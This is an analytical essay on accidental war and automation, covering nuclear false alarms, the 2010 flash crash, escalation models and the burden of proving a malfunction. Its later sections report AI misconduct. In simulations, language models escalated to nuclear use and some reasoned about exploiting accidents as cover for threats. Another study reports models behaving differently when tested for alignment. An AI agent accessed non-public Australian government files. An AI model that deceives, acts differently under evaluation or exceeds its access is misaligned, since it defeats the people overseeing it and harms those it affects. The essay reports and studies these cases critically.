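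Marking AI-assisted reports would take almost no effort and would restore some of the missing information about their origins, so the commanders would have known what to ask. It would not cure automation bias in readers who trust the machine anyway, and a label that appears on every report soon becomes meaningless. According to The Daily Beast, CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying the output. The Pentagon is nonetheless moving quickly, with a strategy announced by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026 that is meant to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told the Global Times that the danger arises when speed takes precedence over verification.

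It is unclear why officials looked at the report again. If a rule required them to check the source before boarding a foreign ship, the system worked, though late. If someone had a doubt, the outcome depended on who was working that day, as it did with Petrov.

### How far an alarm should change a belief

How much anyone should believe an alarm depends on the machine's error rates and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. That earlier probability is called the prior. Bayes's rule combines the two. If *p* is the prior for a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, then

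probability of attack, given an alarm = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

These figures are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Suppose also that in ordinary times the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of the alarms, 99 of some 10,100, would be real. The Patriots had the same problem in 2003, when nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly.

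If a crisis raised the daily probability of attack to 1 in 100, then over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the machine would detect 99, and about 10 false alarms. An alarm from the same machine would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

In the earlier example of Norland and Sudland, striking first looked better than waiting once Norland's leaders thought an attack was more than 60 per cent likely. Their estimate would stay far below that threshold after a peacetime alarm but rise well above it after an alarm in this crisis. If Norland kept its missiles safe in submarines, the threshold would be about 92 per cent, and their estimate would fall just short of it even after the crisis alarm.

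A second sensor changes the result greatly, provided it is independent of the first. The table assumes both have the same error rates.

| | Ordinary day (prior 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives the alarm | About 1% | About 91% |
| The other sensor gives it too | About 91% | More than 99.9% |
| The other sensor, working normally, shows nothing | About 0.01% | About 9% |

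The bottom row describes what happened in November 1979, except that the officers had several sensors showing no missiles, not one. Wright notes that they were sceptical from the start because there was no crisis at the time. They were right to disbelieve the warning, because an attack was unlikely to begin with and the satellites had detected nothing. On these figures, the same lack of detections in a severe crisis would have left about a 9 per cent chance that missiles were on their way. Few leaders would find that comforting, but waiting would still be the better choice for Norland.

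All of this assumes that the two warnings are independent. If both sensors feed one faulty computer, an alarm on the second screen adds no evidence, and a peacetime warning that seems 91 per cent likely to be real is still only 1 per cent likely. It therefore mattered in 1980 that some sensor data reached SAC without passing through NORAD.

The rule also applies to the cargo ship, because very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one manifest in 10,000 concealed such parts, and the chatbot was as accurate as the imaginary warning system, about 9 per cent of the ships it flagged would be carrying them. The war with Iran had probably made the commanders think such a cargo more likely, perhaps with good reason. But a surprising claim about a rare event needed more checking than an ordinary one, and the standard format encouraged them to check both equally.

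Real alarms can include details about the apparent attack, such as the number of missiles. Petrov in effect judged that an American attack was unlikely to consist of five missiles, which counted against the warning however good the satellite was. In a crisis, nobody knows the true prior probability of an attack. Two officers who agree about the machine's reliability but estimate the political danger differently could see the same screen and reach opposite conclusions without either making a logical error.

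### Checks that worked, and what ten alarms can prove

Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was not close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. They argue that the electronics produced false information but people judged it correctly, and that starting the bombers' engines was a precaution, many steps short of an attack. The details support them, since in both years the officers doubted the warning within minutes and nobody telephoned the president.

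Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues in the National Security Archive's summary that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly and had persuaded themselves it was foolproof. The sequence of repairs partly supports him. After November 1979 NORAD separated its test computers from the live system, but this did not prevent a faulty chip from causing the next alarms, and the first repair for the chip failed within three days. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote at the time that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

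Another critic, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, objects to the launch plans that relied on these warnings. In the late 1970s the United States adopted an option to launch its missiles while an attack was still on its way, and Blair argues that this weakened the older safeguard of confirming the attack first. Giving leaders less time to decide can increase the danger even if officers are as careful as before.

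The absence of war does not establish how dangerous the alarms were, as the earlier example of 100 alarms showed. If ten serious alarms, again independent and equally dangerous, each had a probability *r* of causing a war, the chance of getting through all ten without one would be (1 − *r*)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, ten alarms without a war therefore rule out only risks above about 26 per cent each, and are also compatible with a risk of one in a million.

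Counting more alarms lowers the limit, but the lower limit is valid only if the alarms are alike. Counting only the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 gives a limit of about 53 per cent. With the 147 missile display conferences about possible threats, it drops to about 2 per cent. But most of those 147 were probably trivial, and surviving a hundred trivial alarms is little evidence of how a grave one would end.

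The alarms were not independent events, because people learned from them. This should have made later alarms safer, but people also learned to expect false alarms, which could make a real one more dangerous. If an alarm had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study the record, so anyone who can study it will find that no such war happened, even if one was likely.

How the false alarms ended is better evidence about the risk of accidental war than how many there were. In 1979 and 1980, the outcome depended on having sensors that did not share the fault and people with time to check them. An air force can maintain or lose both. The case for reassurance is therefore fairly strong for a false alarm in peacetime. It is weaker for 1983, when one man had to judge the warning before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, and for 2026, when the check came after the aircraft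 had taken off.

Checking a warning against other sensors is also less reliable when two events happen at once, which Sagan considers a particular danger. On the night of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the possible landing area for one missile at first included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, the president's command aircraft began to roll, and the conference ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. The chip failed eleven weeks later. If it had failed that night, officers at SAC would have seen 200 missiles on their screens, and satellites would have confirmed that the Soviet Union had launched some missiles.

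## Two automated systems that respond to each other

In the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the United States reacted to faults in its own equipment. Brezhnev protested to Carter about the November alarm, but no Soviet military response to either is publicly known. If a Soviet computer had been monitoring American airfields with the authority to put Soviet missiles on alert, it could have done so when the American bomber crews started their engines. American sensors would then have detected the Soviet alert as new evidence of an attack. By that point both systems would have been reporting real events, so finding the faulty chip behind the original alarm would not have been enough to end the crisis.

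A flash war is the violent version of this loop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if several nations automate their defences, one error could set off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for anyone to step in. A scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests how this might happen. Governments hard-code "red lines" for their drones, the automated responses are excessive, and each response crosses a more serious red line on the other side. The scenario ends with almost everyone dead, but the argument about rapid escalation depends only on the first few steps.

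Armed forces still have a reason to build such systems. Horowitz and colleagues expect machines' faster reactions to give their owners an advantage, so a country that waits for people to decide may fear losing to one that lets machines act immediately. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans use "hyperwar", for combat that becomes too fast for humans to control. CNAS warns that people might then be unable to manage escalation.

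The usual precedent for a flash war comes from the stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling that afternoon when a fund manager's computer began selling futures at 2.32. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' findings, reports that the trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, rather than arranging one large sale or managing the selling in person.

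The rule is less cautious than it looks, because it limits the seller to a small share of trading volume, and volume does not measure how many people want to buy contracts and keep them. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the seller's contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. To take invented figures, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the seller sells 1,800 in the next. If trading programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the seller sells 5,400, although no lasting buyer has appeared. This can drive the price down without any program malfunctioning.

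By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Long-term sellers as a group had sold about 80,000 net, while long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000. The E-mini reached its lowest price of the day about 13 minutes after the program started. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that the main share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, losing almost $1 trillion in market value during the fall.

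A five-second trading pause ended the fall in the E-mini. An automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the contract trades, imposed it at 2.45:28. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. According to slides from the SEC (2010), the stock market regulator, the rebound began when the pause began. The selling program kept running until 2.51, and if it sold all 75,000 contracts, it sold more than half of them after the pause. Prices therefore recovered while the program that had triggered the fall was still selling, apparently because buyers had used the pause to come back.

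The pause did not cover individual shares, where a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time. In June the SEC approved a wider safeguard that requires every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

### Limits without a shared exchange

The crash ended when CME paused trading, which it could do because buyers and sellers were both using its computers. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) points out that a conflict has no overarching authority to enforce a failsafe, so nobody can switch off Norland's and Sudland's weapons together. A pause also works differently in a market, where low prices attract buyers and the exchange can cancel mistaken trades. In a war, casualties give people a reason to retaliate, and deaths cannot be undone.

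Each army can build limits into its own weapons. It can cap the number of shots, confine a weapon to a small area, or require a person's approval for anything after the first salvo. Some automated defences cannot take part in a flash war, because that requires machines that hit back at the other side's forces. In a 2020 article, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation mentions active protection systems on armoured vehicles, which automatically shoot down incoming anti-tank rockets. Such a system destroys the rocket but does not attack whoever fired it, so a machine on the other side has nothing new to respond to. The foundation is more worried about cyber and electronic warfare, where it thinks defenders will have to let machines react without human approval.

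Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game about one-sided limits, which CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution. It was set six years ahead, in a South China Sea crisis in which both the United States and China had deployed many uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused or cheated. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, argues that this would require little sacrifice, since American engineers would probably program the craft that way anyway. One game cannot prove that the rules would work, but simple arithmetic suggests why restraint by one side might be enough.

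### A simple model of mutual response

Suppose Norland's system answers every hostile act with one *a* times as large, and Sudland's system answers with one *b* times as large. If Sudland's first act has size 1, Norland's reply has size *a*, and Sudland's answer to that has size *ab*. One full exchange has multiplied the original act by *ab*, so after *n* exchanges

size of the latest act = (*ab*)ⁿ.

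Escalation grows if *ab* is greater than 1 and dies away if it is less. The table gives the size of the latest act for some invented values, with each exchange taking 20 seconds.

| Reply rules | After 3 exchanges (1 minute) | After 10 (3 minutes 20 seconds) | After 15 (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1.3, *b* = 1.1 | 2.9 | 36 | 214 |
| *a* = 1.15, *b* = 1.15 | 2.3 | 16 | 66 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
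| *a* = 1.3, *b* = 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

In the first row, neither system overreacts by much, but after ten exchanges the latest act is about 36 times as large as the first. If people need five minutes to review the situation, they can't intervene until after 15 exchanges, when the latest act is about 214 times as large as the first. With a one-minute review, they could intervene when it was about three times as large.

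The escalation in the second row does not require an aggressive policy. Both governments may have programmed their systems to respond in exact proportion, but the exchange still grows if each system overestimates the damage to its own side by 15 per cent.

In the last row Norland replies as strongly as in the first, but the fighting fades because Sudland holds back. If Norland replies with 1.3 times the damage it has suffered, Sudland can stop the fighting from growing by replying with less than 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the damage it has suffered. Sudland then takes more damage than it inflicts, which is hard to justify to its own public.

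Speed determines how many exchanges fit into the time people need for a review, but it does not make an exchange grow. An exchange could plausibly take twenty seconds with jamming, cyber-attacks or guns at close range, but not with most missiles. The BrahMos that India launched by accident in 2022 spent nearly four minutes over Pakistan. If each side's missiles take four minutes to arrive, a full exchange takes eight, and a five-minute review ends before the first exchange is complete.

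The model ignores limits on ammunition and weapon range, which keep growth from continuing for long. Real systems follow rules with thresholds instead of multiplying by a constant, and they sometimes miss an attack or count it twice. A single number for size hides the difference between sinking an empty drone and sinking a submarine with its crew, or between conventional and nuclear weapons. The model also includes no people until the review ends, and their decisions might then make matters worse.

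### Autonomous systems in RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with human players in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea. All four countries had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves.

In the game, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyber-attack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, which had little effect. The United States and Japan then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed. China then began unrestricted submarine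 warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life, and China fired missiles at their fleets. The allied fleets withdrew and China declared victory, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

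RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the foundation's account, misunderstanding and the presence of empty ships seem at least as important as speed. China apparently thought that sinking these ships carried little risk, and did not know how its adversaries would react. The allied players chose to take the step that first killed people, so this was not a flash war.

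RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, as on the allied side, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' caution let China choose when to escalate, and a government that expects this may not want to be cautious.

This was one exploratory game, and other players might have acted differently. It is better evidence of how people might use autonomous systems than of how the systems would behave.

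### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments replace the players with language models, the technology behind chatbots. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the design of an early one, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played the leaders of invented nations, and another model worked out the consequences of their choices. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

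Another early experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gave 107 national security experts and a set of language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one.

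Payne also built accidents into the games. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times through an accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that it chose all-out war, but his main text corrects this.) Both cases were accidental escalation, though in the second GPT-5.2 had deliberately ordered nuclear strikes and the accident made them larger.

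Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. Claude wrote that if the other side thought an accident was deliberate, the accident might provide cover for Claude's next nuclear threat. If a government reasoned like this, its adversary would be right to doubt a later claim of malfunction.

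The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a large enough gain won the game. No model used the eight options for concession or surrender, which Payne finds alarming, but under these rules a concession was usually a step towards losing. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

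In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) accepted less realism in exchange for a larger sample. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent.

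The gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent arises partly because Payne counts games, while Jensen and colleagues count single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 choices. If each choice had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would have included it. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Payne's rules and from crises that worsened turn by turn.

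A model's consistency matters as much as its average to anyone who might rely on it. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from randomness in how language models produce text, which an operator can reduce. But a more consistent model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

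The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. They collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

Smaller changes can also alter the result. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) fixed the first nine rounds of a crisis between two invented countries, let the model choose the tenth move, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In the simulated dispute over Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), reminders of legal norms strongly reduced escalation. The results in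 *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) were stable across models and repeated games, but only within one design. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that human participants, like the models, chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

### What a simulated choice predicts

None of these language models controlled a weapon. The software that aims a ship's gun classifies radar tracks and follows rules, and a chatbot's opinion about a crisis does not predict how that software will behave. The language-model experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about flash war between autonomous weapons.

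The simulations are more relevant to advisory AI tools, but even there they are a poor forecast. Jensen and colleagues point out that a fielded tool has its own instructions, documents and software, and may behave differently from the bare model they tested. The setting can completely change a model's answer, as happened with GPT-5.2 when Payne added a deadline. A tester also cannot be sure that a model will behave the same way in service as in a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference. A defence ministry can use the simulations to identify possible behaviours to look for in the actual tool, but not to estimate how often they would occur.

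The experiments also don't test whether a model gets its facts right, because they mostly give it a scenario to take as true and record what it recommends. In the case of the false report about a Chinese cargo ship in 2026, the chatbot got a fact wrong and people decided how to respond. A model that always recommended caution could still cause a crisis by misidentifying a cargo.

A flash war could also happen through advisers of this sort. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagined one in which American and Chinese leaders authorised a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Such a war would be accidental only in the broad sense, and each government would have had a chance to refuse.

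### Reasons to doubt a flash war

People make mistakes that machines would not. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that a climbing airliner was descending, although their computer had the correct altitude. Machines also do not panic, and engineers can program them to wait. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation could make military communications and command systems harder to disrupt, which would help two governments trying to stop a fight. This is a good argument about errors in one side's system, but it does not address how two systems interact. The trading programs of May 2010 followed their rules accurately, and the trouble came from how the rules combined.

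Another argument is that governments may not retaliate for the loss of a machine. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* with pairs of nearly identical wargames. He explains in War on the Rocks that all the players faced the same shootdown, but he told some that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The players who had lost a drone escalated less. Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk in June 2019 fits this result. The drone was expensive and relations were already bad, but no wider war followed, which The World (2022) attributes to nobody being aboard.

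Lin-Greenberg also argues that countries use force more often when they can send drones, so each incident may be less likely to escalate, but there may be more incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses one crewed aircraft per decade to hostile fire, and each loss has a 10 per cent chance of leading to fighting. Drones cut that chance to 2 per cent, but the country now flies so many that it loses eight per decade. The expected number of fights rises from 0.1 to 0.16 per decade. In RAND's game, China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft eventually led the allies to sink a crewed submarine.

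The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found also depended on people, who knew what they had lost and decided it was not worth a fight. An automated system will not show that restraint unless someone writes it into the rules. In the model, a government that does not retaliate for a lost drone has set *b* to zero, and the exchange stops. A system programmed to answer every attack at 1.1 times its size will retaliate for the lost drone.

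No publicly known case shows two opposed automated systems escalating by themselves. The nearest examples involve only one side. In 1964 the crew of the *Maddox* mistook the noise from the ship's own evasive turns for more torpedoes, and in 2003 Patriot radars operating close together produced a false missile track. The lack of a case is less reassuring because, as far as is publicly known, very few armies have deployed weapons that strike back without a person's approval within range of an enemy's similar weapons. Automated trading had also been spreading for years before trading programs drove the market down together one afternoon in May 2010.

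## Proving to the other side that it was a malfunction

A state that attacked deliberately can still claim that its weapon fired by accident, so the claim alone proves very little. An innocent state has to add something that a guilty one would be reluctant to offer.

How far a gesture should persuade depends on how much likelier an innocent state is to make it than a guilty one. Bayes's rule can be written in terms of odds:

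odds of an accident afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that an innocent state would do this ÷ chance that a guilty state would).

Suppose again that a Norland missile has hit a Sudland patrol boat and that Sudland thinks accident and attack equally likely. This time Norland claims a malfunction and lets Sudland's engineers examine the launcher and its records. Suppose also that 60 per cent of innocent states would allow this, but only 5 per cent of guilty ones. Norland's offer would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 92 per cent. A refusal would lower it to about 30 per cent, which is far from proof of guilt, because innocent states have military secrets too.

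### What a guilty state would rather not do

A message is most convincing if it arrives before the missile, because an attacker who wanted surprise would be unlikely to send it. Telling the other side quickly still helps after the impact. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard, and its officials denied it for three days. Iranian investigators later blamed an air-defence crew that had failed to realign its equipment after moving it, so that the system misread the airliner's direction. That explanation may well be true, but the victims' governments had less reason to believe it because Iran had already lied about the shootdown.

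Explaining a launch quickly is risky because first explanations are often wrong. India at first blamed a technical malfunction for the BrahMos launch of 2022 and later blamed three officers. A government in this position would do better to say at once that the launch was unintended and that it does not yet know the cause, then explain the cause when it knows.

A disclosure is persuasive when it harms the state that makes it. Within seven weeks of the *Vincennes* shootdown, the Pentagon published a censored version of its investigation, which showed that the American crew had misread its own screens. A state inventing a cover story would probably have chosen a more flattering one. Disclosing technical secrets is persuasive for the same reason. If Norland explains how its missile tells friend from foe, Sudland can use the explanation to defeat the missile, so Norland would be unlikely to offer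 it just to support a lie.

Norland also gives something up if it halts similar systems. If it withdraws every launcher of the type that fired, it cannot use them for a second strike, a loss that matters more to a state that was planning one. Sudland can check part of the withdrawal by satellite. But an innocent Norland that fears retaliation will be most reluctant to switch off its defences just when doing so would be most persuasive. It might offer to withdraw the launchers nearest the border first.

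Compensation is weaker evidence, because the sums are small compared with the cost of a war and a state that attacked deliberately would gladly pay them. In 1989 Iraq paid $27.3 million for the 37 sailors it had killed on the American frigate *Stark* two years earlier. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died on Flight 655. Such payments help close a dispute, but they come years too late to affect how a frightened government reacts in the first week.

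Giving investigators access persuades only an accuser who wants to know the answer, even though it should be the strongest evidence. Spain proposed a joint inquiry into the *Maine* in 1898 and Finland proposed one into the shelling of Mainila in 1939, but both accusers declined. After the attack on the *Stark*, Iraq let an American team come to Baghdad but would not let it question the pilot. The United States, which was leaning towards Iraq in the war with Iran and did not want a quarrel, still accepted that the attack was a mistake.

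### Belgrade, May 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, six weeks into NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The bombs went where their guidance systems sent them, so Washington had to convince Beijing that it had meant to hit a different target without having a technical malfunction to offer as evidence.

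The defense secretary, William Cohen, first blamed an outdated map, but in June Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, took a fuller account to Beijing. The CIA had wanted to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, and it had the street address. To find the building, an officer compared house numbers on parallel streets and estimated where the agency's number should be. This technique, which is used for rough navigation on land, led him to the embassy, a few hundred metres from the real target. The military then checked the site against its databases of buildings that pilots must not hit. Those databases still placed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996, so the checks found no problem. One intelligence officer suspected that the location was wrong and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

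China told Pickering that the explanation was unconvincing. It argued that the embassy was well known, that American diplomats had visited it, and that the United States had the best intelligence services in the world, so it seemed improbable that so many people could have missed it. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that this was the only target in the campaign that his agency had nominated by itself. That might explain the incompetence, but to a suspicious reader it suggested a plot.

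The long chain of errors is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because the reviewers relied on databases with the same outdated entry. Their checks were no more independent than two warning screens fed by one faulty computer. NATO also had reason not to attack deliberately, because it needed a Security Council resolution to end the war and China could have vetoed it.

Some people outside China also doubted the official account. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported, citing unnamed NATO officers, that the United States had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. The American and British governments denied it, and a *New York Times* investigation the following spring found no evidence that the attack was deliberate.

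In the days after the bombing, crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights. The two presidents had agreed on a direct telephone line in 1998, but Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton until 14 May, a week after the bombs fell. China demanded an apology, a full investigation, publication of the findings, and punishment of those responsible.

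Clinton apologised several times. In July the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. In December it agreed to pay another $28 million for the building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American missions. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, which China considered inadequate. By then the crisis was long over. The presidents had met in September, and in November their governments had signed a trade agreement that cleared much of the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

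The United States did most of what an innocent state can do, though slowly, and China never accepted its explanation. The crisis ended because China wanted to trade with the United States and had no wish to fight it over Yugoslavia. Two governments with armies facing each other across a disputed border could not count on each other to be as patient.

### Why a software fault is hard to show

Engineers from both countries can examine and test a cracked valve, but a software fault exists mainly as a record that the accused state made and could have edited. A deliberate launch and a faulty one may also produce the same log entry, which records that the system classified a ship as hostile and fired.

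Many software faults also cannot be reproduced. NORAD's staff could not reproduce the failure of November 1979, even though they had the machine and no reason to deceive themselves. Faults in machine learning systems are harder still to pin down, because the system's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers and no single one is defective. Norland's engineers might show that a slightly different camera angle makes the system mistake a fishing boat for a missile boat. That would prove to Sudland that the error was possible, but not that it happened on Tuesday.

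Inspection is also riskier, because anyone who can read the targeting software can copy it or look for ways to deceive it. Trucks driving launchers into sheds are fairly convincing evidence of a switch-off, but a changed software setting is almost worthless as evidence because an operator can reverse it in a second.

Cryptography could partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Norland could send Sudland a hash of each log entry as soon as its weapons produce it. The hashes would reveal practically nothing about the contents if Norland added random characters to each entry before hashing it. After an accident, Norland would hand over only the entries for that hour, and Sudland could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them since. Inspectors could also feed the recorded sensor data into a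 sealed copy of the software and see whether it fired again.

Neither method would catch a state that had planted the "malfunction" in advance. Either method would also have to be in place before the accident, and two governments on bad terms may not agree on one. But it would rule out the easiest lie, which is to fabricate a log after the event.

### Files on an Australian portal

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, can cause the same problem of proof without firing a weapon. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to the reported chronology, an agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the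 government on 10 September. On those dates, the explanation came more than ten weeks after the intrusion and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

Australia is an American ally and had little cause to suspect an attack by Washington. If the files had been Chinese, Beijing might have found the intrusion before the company did, traced it to computers in the United States, and suspected an American intelligence service. If asked about it in July, the US government would have truthfully denied involvement, because even the company did not yet know. When the company confessed in September, it would have seemed to Beijing that the government had lied and that the company was covering for it.

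Governments expect foreign spies to look for their files and seldom treat it as a reason for war. A software agent that strayed into the network of a missile-warning system would be far more dangerous, because a country might expect an enemy to interfere with its warning systems just before attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers a case in which agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

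Companies normally wait for their lawyers and engineers to establish the facts before reporting a malfunction. When the malfunction involves rival states, the government would need to hear within hours, so the company has to report its suspicion before it understands what happened.

### Four agreements between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements for moments like these.

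| Agreement | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | A permanent direct link for emergencies, and prompt delivery of each message to the head of government | Whether anyone uses it |
| Accidents agreement, September 1971 | Safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons; immediate notice of certain unexplained nuclear incidents and warning-system problems; every effort to disarm or destroy a stray weapon | Conventional weapons |
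| Incidents at Sea, May 1972 | Ships keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and do not aim weapons in mock attacks; the navies meet every year | Fixed minimum distances |
| Dangerous military activities, June 1989 | Troops avoid straying across borders, dangerous use of lasers, and harmful interference with command networks; both sides make contact and settle incidents without force | How to show that an intrusion was unintentional |

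The hotline was originally a teleprinter link, because the two governments wanted written messages that translators could check. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that their only purpose was to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed the message on to Egypt's president. Because Johnson explained the flight before anyone could misread it, he did not have to prove its purpose afterwards.

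The 1971 agreement comes closest to requiring a state to disclose a malfunction. Each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applies when warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference. The agreement still leaves governments some discretion. In a false alarm like that of November 1979, when the "missiles" were test data, a government could conclude that it had nothing to report.

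Admiral Crowe, who had reviewed the *Vincennes* investigation, signed the 1989 agreement for the United States. The agreement covers soldiers and equipment that enter the other side's territory because of circumstances beyond their control or unintentional actions by personnel. A drone that crosses a border because of its own navigation error does not clearly fit that wording.

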